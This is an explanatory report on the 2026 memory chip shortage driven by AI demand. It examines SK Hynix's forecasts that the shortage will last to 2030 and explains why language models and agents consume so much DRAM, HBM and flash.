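# The AI-driven memory chip shortage of 2026 and SK Hynix's forecast that it will last until 2030

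## Memory chips, their makers and how the shortage began

The memory chip shortage of 2026 is a worldwide scarcity of the chips that hold data in computers, phones, cars and data centres. It began when companies building data centres for the artificial intelligence (AI) boom ordered more memory than chipmakers could supply. Prices rose, and makers of other electronics had to pay more or go without. In August 2026 Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast memory revenue of $837 billion for the year, up from $220 billion in 2025. That would be 54% of all semiconductor revenue, twice the share in 2025.

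Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply most of the world's memory chips. On 16 March 2026, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said the shortage could last another four to five years, up to 2030 (Williams, *SK hynix warns memory shortage could last up to 2030*). Buyers and analysts have since argued about that date.

### What each kind of memory does

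When someone opens a document on a laptop, the processor copies it from storage into DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the fast memory that holds whatever the machine is currently using. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a microscopic capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Because the charge leaks, the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off.

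DRAM comes in several standards. PCs and servers use DDR, and most new ones take its fifth generation, DDR5, though many machines still run on DDR4. A board with DDR4 slots will not accept DDR5, so a buyer who runs short of one cannot use the other instead. Phones use LPDDR, a version that draws less power.

HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM dies used with AI processors, which do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory modules can deliver the numbers. The memory maker places four to sixteen dies on top of a control chip and connects them vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor and has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, compared with 64 in an ordinary DDR module. The dies come out of the same factories as the memory in a laptop.

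Phones and solid-state drives (SSDs) store saved files, such as a document before anyone opens it, in NAND flash. A NAND cell traps charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. Most NAND stores three or four bits in each cell by distinguishing many levels of charge, which makes it cheap per gigabyte but shortens its lifespan and makes it less reliable. SLC (single-level cell) NAND stores only one bit per cell. It costs more per bit but can be rewritten far more times, so it suits network equipment, factory machines and cars.

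NOR flash also keeps its contents without power, but it holds much less data. Its wiring lets a processor read any single byte directly and even run a program straight from the chip, so designers use it for the code that a device needs when it starts up. A home router contains only a few megabytes of NOR flash but cannot start without it.

### From wafer to module

These chips are made on wafers, silicon discs that are usually 300 mm across. Over several months, machines in a factory (a "fab") deposit, pattern and etch layer after layer until the wafer carries hundreds of identical rectangular circuits called dies, sometimes more than a thousand if the dies are small. The maker tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and seals the working ones in packages, the black rectangles on a circuit board. A package may hold one DRAM die or a stack of NAND dies. Eight or more DRAM packages on a small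 board make a memory module, and a few NAND packages with a controller chip make an SSD.

The industry measures a DRAM factory's capacity by how many wafers it can start in a month. The factory's output in bits also depends on the type of DRAM it makes, because a wafer of HBM dies yields fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM dies.

### Who makes memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung's DRAM revenue was $72.8 billion, SK Hynix's $55.3 billion and Micron's $39.8 billion, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Nearly all of the factories are in Asia, including most of Micron's. The only commercial memory plant in the United States, Micron's in Virginia, makes older chips for cars, aerospace, defence and industry, according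 to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary that draws on The Wall Street Journal.

Counterpoint Research, which also tracks the market, reports almost the same shares. It also lists CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), the largest Chinese DRAM maker. Its third-quarter DRAM shares appear in iFeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The older DRAM shares and the HBM shares come from its own *global dram and hbm market share* (2026).

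| Maker | Home country | DRAM revenue, Q2 2025 | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | HBM revenue, Q2 2025 | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 39% | 29% | 64% | 50% |
| Micron | United States | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | China | 4% | 9% | – | – |

The HBM shares may already be out of date. In October, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in third-quarter HBM revenue, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM.

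Those rough estimates put HBM at only about an eighth of the two companies' DRAM revenue, based on TrendForce's totals for the same quarter. HBM started the shortage, but by late 2026 ordinary DRAM brought in most of the money. Counterpoint's figures, reported by iFeng, are consistent with this. HBM revenue nearly doubled, while revenue from DDR rose by 500% in a year and revenue from LPDDR by almost 400%.

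This also explains why the table shows SK Hynix losing a large part of its DRAM share even though it led in HBM, the product at the centre of the boom. Contract prices for HBM fell in 2026, according to TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*, while those for ordinary DRAM soared. HBM made up a larger part of SK Hynix's shipments than of its rivals', which held back its average selling price in the second quarter, as TrendForce explained in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). SK Hynix's DRAM share fell to 25% that quarter but recovered in the next, after the company sharply raised its prices for cloud customers.

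Three smaller Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, make older kinds of DRAM. Nanya, the biggest of them, had $4.2 billion of revenue in the third quarter, about 2% of the market. These companies grew faster than any of the big three because they were filling gaps left by the larger makers' move to newer production technology. Nanya's revenue rose 60% in that quarter, Evertiq reported.

NAND has a longer list of makers. Samsung had 28% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 19% and Kioxia, a Japanese company that was once part of Toshiba, 15%, according to Counterpoint data reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (Kwon, 2026). Sandisk, Kioxia's American manufacturing partner, and Micron are also large sellers. China's YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) came fifth by revenue, with 13%, but third by bits shipped, with 16%, because it sells relatively few of the expensive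 products for servers. Specialists, including Winbond and Macronix in Taiwan and GigaDevice in China, make most NOR flash and SLC NAND.

Very little of the growth in these revenues came from selling more memory. In *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, Choi (2026) found that third-quarter NAND revenue was about 400% higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits sold rose 14%. DRAM revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier, and Counterpoint put the growth in bits at only about 4%.

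### From glut to scarcity, 2023 to August 2026

Three years earlier, the makers had more memory than they could sell. Demand for electronics had dropped after the chip shortages of 2020 to 2022, the world economy was slow, and computer makers were spending less. Samsung's operating profit for the first quarter of 2023 fell by an estimated 96% from a year earlier, to 600 billion won, and the company cut memory production, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RAM*.

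A convenient measure of memory prices throughout this period is the contract price, which a memory maker agrees with a large buyer, of a plain 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs. It fell from $4.10 in September 2021 to a low of $1.30 in September 2023, as KED Global's *Average fixed transaction DRAM price in Sept bottoms out at $1.30* shows. In October 2023 the price rose to $1.50, the first increase in 27 months, Hwang (2023) reported in *DRAM contract prices rebound after 27 months on rising demand*. The entire DRAM industry's revenue was $13.48 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to DRAMeXchange's *Contract Prices Bottom Out in Q3* (2023). TrendForce's total for the third quarter of 2026 is fourteen times as large.

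The slump probably contributed to the shortage. Companies that had just cut production because they lacked buyers had little reason to order new factories, which take years to build.

The recovery in 2024 was uneven. Generative AI had created a market for HBM almost from nothing, and the makers that could supply it did well. DRAM revenue reached $26.02 billion in the third quarter, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry’s Revenue Rose by 13.6% QoQ for 3Q24* (2024) attributed the rise to HBM and server memory. The Taiwanese makers, which depended on consumer DRAM, lagged. Some accounts date the shortage from 2024, which may be right for HBM but looks too early for ordinary memory, since sellers of a scarce product do not usually fall behind the market. Contract prices for most kinds of DRAM did not start rising again until the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps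 17.1%* (2025).

April 2025 is a better starting point for the shortage. The price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose for eleven months in a row from that month, as Sozinov showed in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*. PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies (firms such as Amazon and Microsoft that rent out computing from large data centres) were buying more at the same time, and memory makers' surplus stocks shrank faster.

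Meanwhile, the big three were prioritizing HBM and server memory, which left less capacity for older products such as DDR4. Demand for DDR4 did not fall as much as supply. As DDR5 prices rose, builders of cheap PCs kept using DDR4, and motherboard makers released new models for it. In some cases, DDR4 came to cost more than DDR5.

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. In late November TrendForce (2025) predicted that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 45–50% in a single quarter. Micron announced in December that it would drop Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

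The squeeze on HBM probably became a general shortage mainly because cloud companies changed what they were buying. Until then, they had mostly ordered HBM and other memory for AI servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that as AI work moved from training models to running them for users, these companies began to expand their general-purpose servers too, and placed large extra orders for ordinary server memory modules of many sizes. Those modules contain conventional DRAM, so the cloud companies were now competing with PC makers for factory output. DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 came to $53.58 billion, and Samsung regained first place from SK Hynix.

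In the first quarter of 2026 revenue rose a further 81%, to $97 billion. The big cloud operators were willing to pay higher prices to secure supply, and other customers followed, TelecomLead reported. Revenue grew another 59.5% in the second quarter. Bit shipments grew only modestly, and the makers allotted most of their additional capacity to servers. By 30 June shortages had spread beyond HBM and premium DRAM to almost every category of memory, Han (2026) wrote in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*.

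TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated on August 25 that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $25 that month, about nineteen times its 2023 low. An 8-gigabyte module needs eight such chips, so the chips for one module cost a PC maker about $10 in September 2023 and $200 in August 2026.

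The retail price of a 64-gigabyte pair of DDR5 modules also rose, from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026).

High prices had begun to push some buyers towards lower-capacity modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*, and CXMT's revenue from servers overtook its revenue from phones for the first time. Demand for PCs was weak, and TrendForce expected laptop shipments to fall by 10.5% over the year. Sozinov reported on 2 September that PC makers were nevertheless trying to build up more than ten weeks of memory stock because they feared that supply would be even tighter by the end of the year.

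## What a shortage is and what SK Hynix predicted

PC makers trying to build up ten weeks of memory stock in September 2026 could evidently still buy memory, but at far higher prices than a year earlier. Whether that counts as a shortage, and whether SK Hynix's forecast proves correct, depends on how "shortage" is defined. A buyer and a shareholder could disagree about whether the same market in 2029 matched the forecast.

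### Four meanings of "shortage"

People use the word for at least four situations:

- Buyers cannot get the chips at any price.
- Suppliers deliver only part of what customers order.
- At last year's price, buyers would take more chips than the factories can make.
- Chips sell for far more than they cost to produce.

Memory can be short at last year's price even when nobody is waiting for a delivery. A PC maker might order all the modules it wants at three times that price and receive every one. At last year's price, it and its competitors would have built more PCs, and the factories could not have supplied enough memory for them all. The higher price drove away enough buyers for the rest to get what they ordered. Memory probably also sells for far more than it costs to make, unless the chipmaker's costs have tripled too.

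In a market this large, buyers who pay enough can usually get chips during a shortage. Full factories cannot produce more this month at any price, but these buyers can outbid others for the available supply. A buyer may still find none if a device works with only one chip and the chip's manufacturer has stopped producing it or has promised the whole output to others.

HBM is the clearest case of partly filled orders. On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix's managers told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, according to the AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Price does little to close this gap because HBM makers and their customers fix volumes and prices in advance, and SK Hynix had already settled both for 2027 with its main customers. The figure may exaggerate the real need, since a customer who expects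 to receive half of its order has a reason to ask for double.

"Demand exceeds supply" is only clear at a stated price. Suppose factories can make 100 units and buyers would take 125 at $10 each, so supply is 20% below demand. If the price rises to $30 and buyers cut their orders to 100, the factories can fill every order, but supply is still 20% below what buyers would take at $10. Something like this happened to ordinary DRAM in 2026, when buyers paid almost five times as much as a year earlier for about 4% more bits. Some of the lost demand was for PCs and phones. On the October call, SK Hynix said it expected shipments of both to fall because of memory costs and scarce supply.

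"Last year's price" also changes from year to year. If DRAM costs the same in 2028 as in 2027, supply could match demand at last year's price while memory still costs many times what it did in 2023. A forecast that runs to 2030 needs a fixed base year, and 2025 is a reasonable choice because it came before the steepest price rises.

SK hynix's prices were far above its costs in the third quarter. The company reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026), so it took in almost five won for every won of operating cost. Its profit for the quarter was well above the record 47 trillion won it had earned in all of 2025.

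Such margins are a symptom of scarcity, but they do not prove that any customer is going without chips. A few sellers who all held back production could charge the same prices and still fill every order. Memory makers also need profits in good years to cover losses in bad ones, such as SK Hynix's operating loss in 2023.

### The forecast from October 2025 to October 2026

SK Hynix and its parent, SK Group, made the forecast several times and changed it over time. The table lists the main statements by SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won, SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung, and SK Hynix itself.

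| Date | Speaker and occasion | What would be scarce | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | SK Hynix, results call | HBM | Through 2027 |
| 16 March 2026 | Chey, Nvidia's GTC conference, San Jose | Wafer capacity, by more than 20% | Possibly until 2030 |
| 2 June 2026 | Chey, Computex trade fair, Taipei | Memory | Through 2030 |
| 10 July 2026 | Kwak, Nasdaq listing, New York | Memory, with 2027 the worst year ever; SK Hynix's own capacity | Beyond 2030 for its own capacity |
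| 17 July 2026 | Chey, business forum, Jeju | Memory, with a wider gap in 2027 | Through 2027 |
| 27 August 2026 | Kwak, groundbreaking, Indiana | Memory | To the end of 2030 |
| 28 October 2026 | SK Hynix, third-quarter results | Memory | Through 2030 |

In October 2025, SK Hynix's forecast still covered only HBM. The company expected HBM supply to stay tight relative to demand through 2027, as reported in Asiae's *SK Hynix* (2025).

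#### Chey in March and June

The following March, Chey extended the claim to the whole industry and by another three years. He was speaking to reporters at GTC, the annual conference of Nvidia, which designs AI processors and buys much of its HBM from SK Hynix. He said the shortage "could continue until 2030" and that he expected "more than a 20% shortage of the wafers" (Yang, Cherney and colleagues, 2026, *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030*). He meant that factories lacked the capacity to process wafers, not that the blank silicon discs had run out.

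Reporters understood the 20% differently. In The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026), Chey expects the shortfall to "persist at over 20 percent through 2030". Kamil (2026), in *Memory Chip Shortage Could Last Until 2030, SK Group Chairman Warns*, took the figure to mean that wafer supply is currently more than 20% behind demand. The first reading is a much bolder prediction, because the gap would have to stay above 20% for almost five years, whereas the second leaves the size of the later shortage unknown. The words that Yang and colleagues quote fit either reading, so it is safer to treat the 20% as an estimate for March 2026.

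As Yang and colleagues quote him, Chey expected that adding wafer capacity would take four to five years. In some accounts of the same remarks, it is the shortage that will last "another four to five years". The 2030 date seems to come from adding the time needed to build capacity to 2026. Chey did not estimate at GTC how much memory AI will need in 2030.

Chey did not say at what price supply fell short. According to Asiae's *Chey Tae-won* (2026), he said that Kwak would soon announce a plan to stabilise DRAM prices and that the group was trying to expand wafer supply for the same purpose. A maker that holds its prices below what buyers would pay has to ration its chips in some other way. If such a plan worked before new factories opened, the shortage would appear more as partly filled orders and less as high prices.

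At Computex on 2 June, Chey replaced his earlier "could" with "will", telling reporters that "the memory bottleneck will continue through 2030", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026). He also promised to double SK Hynix's wafer capacity within five years and said that a new factory takes at least three years to build. This time he said that supply and demand set prices and that he could not control them. TrendForce's *SK Chair Sees Memory Shortage Through 2030* (2026), based on a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, says in its text that Chey expected "tightness" to persist, a milder word than the headline's "shortage".

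The March wording, "until 2030," and the June wording, "through 2030," can differ by a year. A shortage that ends in January 2030 fits only the March wording.

#### Kwak on the day of the Nasdaq listing

Kwak made his strongest forecast on 10 July, the day SK Hynix shares began trading in New York. He predicted that 2027 would be "the worst year in the industry's history from the supply perspective", according to Yang and Li in *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*. He then said customer demand would stay above "our supply capacity even beyond 2030".

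This forecast gives the latest date that anyone at SK Hynix has given, but it is also the narrowest claim, because the word "our" limits it to one company. SK Hynix's customers could want more chips than it can make while Samsung or Micron has enough to spare, in which case the industry would have no shortage. The headline on Yang and Li's article omits "our", so it reads as a forecast for the whole market.

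Kwak did not say so explicitly, but if 2027 is the worst year, the shortage should ease from 2028, even if it does not end.

In another interview after the listing, Kwak said that customers were signing long contracts because "they believe" the shortage will last, as 杨 reported in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*. The contracts are good evidence that customers expect a long shortage, but weaker evidence that there will be one, since customers may have based their expectations partly on what memory makers told them.

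Chey made two more predictions that month. According to 이 (2026), *최태원 "AI가 반도체 사이클 바꿨다…AGI까지 수요 폭증"*, a report of 11 July, he expected enormous amounts of AI training to continue until developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He didn't say when that would happen, so the prediction can't be tested by a particular date.

At a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry forum on Jeju, Chey said that the gap between demand and supply would be much wider in 2027 than in 2026 and that memory demand would grow by more than 50%, according to 조 (2026), *최태원 "내년 메모리 수요 50% 이상 증가… 美에도 팹 지어야*. *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* (Moon, 2026) likewise reported that he expected demand to far exceed supply through 2027 despite the industry's expansion. This agrees with Kwak's "worst year" forecast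 but doesn't cover 2028 or later.

#### Kwak in Indiana

On 27 August Kwak attended the groundbreaking for a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, where SK Hynix will assemble HBM from DRAM wafers made in South Korea. He expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). His forecast clarified whether the company meant the start or the end of that year.

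Reports differ on how strong a word Kwak used. *SK hynix CEO Noh-Jung Kwak* (Lee, 2026) quotes him in English as expecting a "supply shortage". The Korean quotation in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어* (황, 2026) translates as a "tight supply and demand situation", although the article's headline uses the Korean for "supply shortage". In a tight market, stocks are low, prices are firm, and an accident at one factory would cause trouble, but every order can still arrive in full. If the Korean quotation is accurate, Kwak's forecast may have been milder than most headlines suggested.

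When asked how long the shortage would last, he first said that nobody could know exactly. Of the four reports, only 赵's *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底* includes this remark. He saw no clear signs of a downturn and thought any later one would be mild because customers now help develop the chips they buy.

The forecast was already six months old in September 2026, when Jason Chen, the chief executive of the PC maker Acer, rejected it. His response may be why some accounts date the forecast to late September. The nearest known statements to that date are Kwak's in Indiana, a month earlier, and the company's results, a month later.

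#### The October results

SK Hynix included the forecast in its third-quarter results press release on 28 October. It expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced manufacturing processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Reporters again differed over how certain the company was. Nam wrote in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) that the shortage "would likely persist", while Ganglani wrote in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) that it "could persist".

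By then, SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. On the call, managers said that its DRAM and HBM capacity was effectively sold out through 2029. They were including volumes still under negotiation, which they thought very likely to become orders. Up to half of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was therefore counted as sold but not yet under a long-term agreement.

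On the call, the company also forecast much slower growth in demand than Chey had. In July he expected memory demand to grow by more than 50% in 2027. In October the company expected DRAM demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage and NAND demand by a high-teens percentage. The October figures were for "achievable" demand, in 董's translation, meaning the growth that the available supply would allow. Chey seems to have meant what customers would like to buy. Achievable demand by definition cannot run far ahead of supply, so a forecast of it will not show a shortage even if many orders go unfilled.

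Together, the figures give a rough idea of what the company expected. Suppose supply is 20% below demand in 2026, with 100 units available and 125 wanted. If desired demand grows by 50% and supply by 25%, buyers will want 187.5 units in 2027 and get 125, leaving supply a third below demand. This calculation combines an estimate for wafers with figures for memory and DRAM from two different speakers, so it shows only that Chey's widening gap and the company's modest growth figure can both be right.

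### How much weight the speakers deserve

SK Hynix benefits when customers and investors expect a long shortage, because customers sign five-year contracts sooner and investors pay more for the shares. Several of the statements came when investors were listening closely. The July listing raised $26.5 billion, and a week later Chey told the Jeju forum that SK Hynix shares were likely to rise over the long term, according to Yonhap's *SK chief says SK hynix shares likely to trend upward* (2026). By late October the shares had fallen just over 50% from their mid-year peak, Ganglani reported, and they rose 10.9% on the day of the results.

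The forecast may still be right. SK Hynix knows its own orders and building schedule better than any outsider, so its statements about 2027 and 2028 are fairly strong evidence for its own products. Its advantage is much smaller for 2029 and 2030, when the balance of supply and demand will depend on what its rivals build and what cloud companies spend, neither of which SK Hynix controls.

### What would prove the forecast wrong

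The October version of the forecast is the best one to test because it is the most recent and covers the whole market. However, it doesn't specify the price at which demand will exceed supply. Suppose that in 2029 the 64-gigabyte pair of DDR5 modules that cost $240 in 2025 sells for $600, less than half its 2026 price, and every shop has plenty. Hardly anyone shopping for memory would call that a shortage, but buyers would still want more at $240 than the factories could make. Measured at 2025 prices, the forecast would be true in this case and at almost any higher price, so it does not predict much.

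Unfilled orders are a stricter test. The forecast would be wrong if, in 2028 or 2029, customers without long-term agreements could get all the DRAM and NAND they ordered, while contract prices fell for several quarters and the makers' unsold stocks grew. Falling prices alone would not be enough, because memory could halve in price from its 2026 level and still be scarce. Growing stocks would show that the factories were making more than customers wanted even at the lower price. If the makers then cut production, as Samsung did in 2023, the evidence that the shortage had ended would be nearly conclusive.

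The market outside SK Hynix's long-term agreements is the best guide to whether the shortage is continuing, because the company's own sales could stay strong after it ended. The agreements include deposits and keep prices within an agreed range, so SK Hynix could sell everything it makes at good prices through 2029 while other sellers looked for buyers. Customers might even take deliveries they did not need and store the chips.

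Kwak's claim that 2027 will be the worst year in the industry's history can be checked first. If deliveries improve and prices fall that year, the claim will have been wrong, and the case for a shortage lasting until 2030 will look weaker too. Forecasts for dates nearer 2030 will take longer to check. Even UBS, a bank whose July forecast was more cautious, expected DRAM to remain undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028.

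Kwak also said in July that demand from SK Hynix's customers would exceed the company's own capacity beyond 2030. That could be true even if there is a glut in 2029, because its customers could still want more HBM than it can make while ordinary memory is oversupplied elsewhere.

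## Why AI systems need so much memory

SK Hynix's customers want so much HBM because a language model has to read a huge amount of data for every word it produces. Part of that data is the model itself, and the rest is a record of the conversation so far, which grows as the conversation continues. The hardware needs enough memory to hold all this data, and the memory has to be fast enough to deliver it each time.

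### The weights and the KV cache

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which its developers set during training. The memory they need is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each needs 140 GB for its weights alone.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The processor first works through all the tokens in a question together, a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode.

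To produce the next token, every layer of the model has to take the earlier tokens into account. It uses two lists of numbers for each of them: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is now, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same for the rest of the conversation, so the system stores them instead of calculating them again. This store is the KV (key-value) cache. Its size is:

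*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value*

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A layer divides its keys and values among several parallel units called heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores for each key or value.

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per value, its cache needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. The same token stored as plain text takes up around four bytes. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs a cache of 43 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the same result for this model.

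In small models, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 16 GB of weights, and its cache for a text of that length would be 17 GB.

Everyone using the same machine can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The caches for four novel-length conversations with the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 172 GB, more than the model itself. How much memory an AI company needs therefore depends heavily on how many people use its models at once and how long their conversations are.

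### Why the processor waits

During decode, the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each token, though some newer models, described below, use only part of their weights each time. Suppose the processor can read 8 terabytes a second and do 2 quadrillion calculations a second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's B200, a processor from 2024. Reading 140 GB of weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two calculations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the processor spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

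Serving many users together reduces the waste, because the processor reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every conversation in the group. With about 250 conversations, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights.

However, the 250 caches also have to fit in memory, and they need 336 GB even if each conversation is only 4,096 tokens long. A B200 has 192 GB of HBM, which leaves 52 GB once the weights are loaded. That is enough for 38 such conversations, or for one of 131,072 tokens. Real services spread a model over several processors, but they face the same trade-off. The caches also add traffic, and Patel and Singh point out that grouping users doesn't speed up reading them, because no two conversations share a cache.

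Extra HBM can allow longer conversations. It can also make an AI service cheaper to run, because more users can share each pass through the model's weights. This probably explains much of why AI companies kept ordering HBM at prices that would have put off a laptop maker.

### HBM in each generation of accelerator

The amount of memory in accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing in AI data centres, has grown quickly. The table uses the specifications that Nvidia and AMD announced.

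| Accelerator | Year | HBM | Bandwidth (data read per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 1 TB (original plan) | – |

The 2026 models use HBM4. Samsung's version holds 36 GB in a stack of twelve dies and is fast enough for Rubin, according to SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 NVIDIA and Broadcom CPO* (2026). Rubin has eight stacks of that size, and the MI455X has twelve. AMD signed a preliminary agreement with Samsung in March 2026 to secure HBM4 for the MI455X (AMD, 2026).

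Between the B300 and Rubin, Nvidia almost tripled memory bandwidth but left capacity unchanged. Rubin Ultra was supposed to bring the next big increase in capacity. But Nvidia announced that plan in 2025, before memory became so scarce, and planned accelerators may end up with less memory.

### Why agents also need server memory and SSDs

While a chatbot answers one question at a time, an AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Each result goes into the model's context, the text it takes into account, so the KV cache grows with every step. On 29 May 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast for the year's memory revenue from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion and gave this move from single questions to continuous loops as one reason for higher DRAM demand.

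Output has grown longer even when models don't use tools, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they reply. According to Nvidia figures in TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026), the average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since the second half of 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that output would add 10 to 13 GB to the cache for one question. Nvidia sells hardware for generating these tokens, and its average may not be typical of everyday use.

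While an agent waits for a program to finish or for its user to reply, its cache sits idle in expensive HBM. The operator can delete the cache and redo the prefill later, which takes time and computing power, or move the cache to cheaper memory and fetch it when needed. In March 2025, Nvidia released Dynamo, software that moves rarely used caches first to the server's ordinary DRAM and then to SSDs.

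In January 2026 Nvidia added a platform called CMX, which puts racks of SSDs between a server's own drives and the data centre's shared storage. TrendForce reported that one rack holds about 9,600 TB. That is enough for more than 220,000 caches of 43 GB. Moving a cache out of HBM therefore saves the scarcest kind of memory but adds to the demand for NAND, the flash memory in SSDs, which was also in short supply in 2026.

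Agents also raise demand for server DRAM because the programs they use run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which need their own memory, while the model runs on the accelerator. TrendForce expected the ratio of CPU to accelerator work to rise from between 1:4 and 1:8 to about 1:1. The research firm Omdia made a similar forecast in April, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). That month, TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) described ordinary server memory as a primary design constraint, because a server may now have to handle thousands of sessions at once.

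Nvidia designed its Vera CPU for AI agents, and it supports up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X memory, three times as much as its predecessor. By July, however, Nvidia had decided to halve the capacity of the LPDDR5X modules in its next Vera Rubin systems. TrendForce attributed the change to the amount of LPDDR that suppliers had allotted to Nvidia for 2027, and said Nvidia's need for memory had not fallen. If so, low shipments to AI data centres in 2027 would be poor evidence of low demand.

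### The memory wall

Engineers call the gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data the "memory wall". William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term in 1995 (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, *AI and Memory Wall*, 2024). Suppose a processor has to fetch data from DRAM for one operation in five and finds the rest in its own small, fast memory. If a fetch takes longer than five operations, DRAM limits the overall speed, and a faster processor will not finish any sooner.

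Gholami and colleagues found that, over 20 years, the peak computing speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years and DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold. In total, peak computing speed rose about 60,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth about 100-fold.

HBM has narrowed the gap but has not closed it. On 23 August 2026 Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, told the Hot Chips conference at Stanford University that computing performance was growing about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold. If both trends continued for six years, computing performance would grow about 27-fold and bandwidth less than eightfold.

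From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, the bandwidth of each HBM stack in Nvidia's accelerators doubled every two years, which is close to Micron's figure. Total bandwidth per accelerator grew faster, about 6.6-fold over the period or roughly 2.6-fold every two years, because Nvidia also went from five stacks to eight.

Adding more stacks is therefore one way around the wall, but it uses more DRAM. Sreeramaneni said memory already makes up around 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, 2026). Taller stacks are another option, but they are harder to cool. HBM has gone from four layers to sixteen and may pass twenty, according to 황's report on the same talk, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리"* (2026).

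### A slow machine and a short supply

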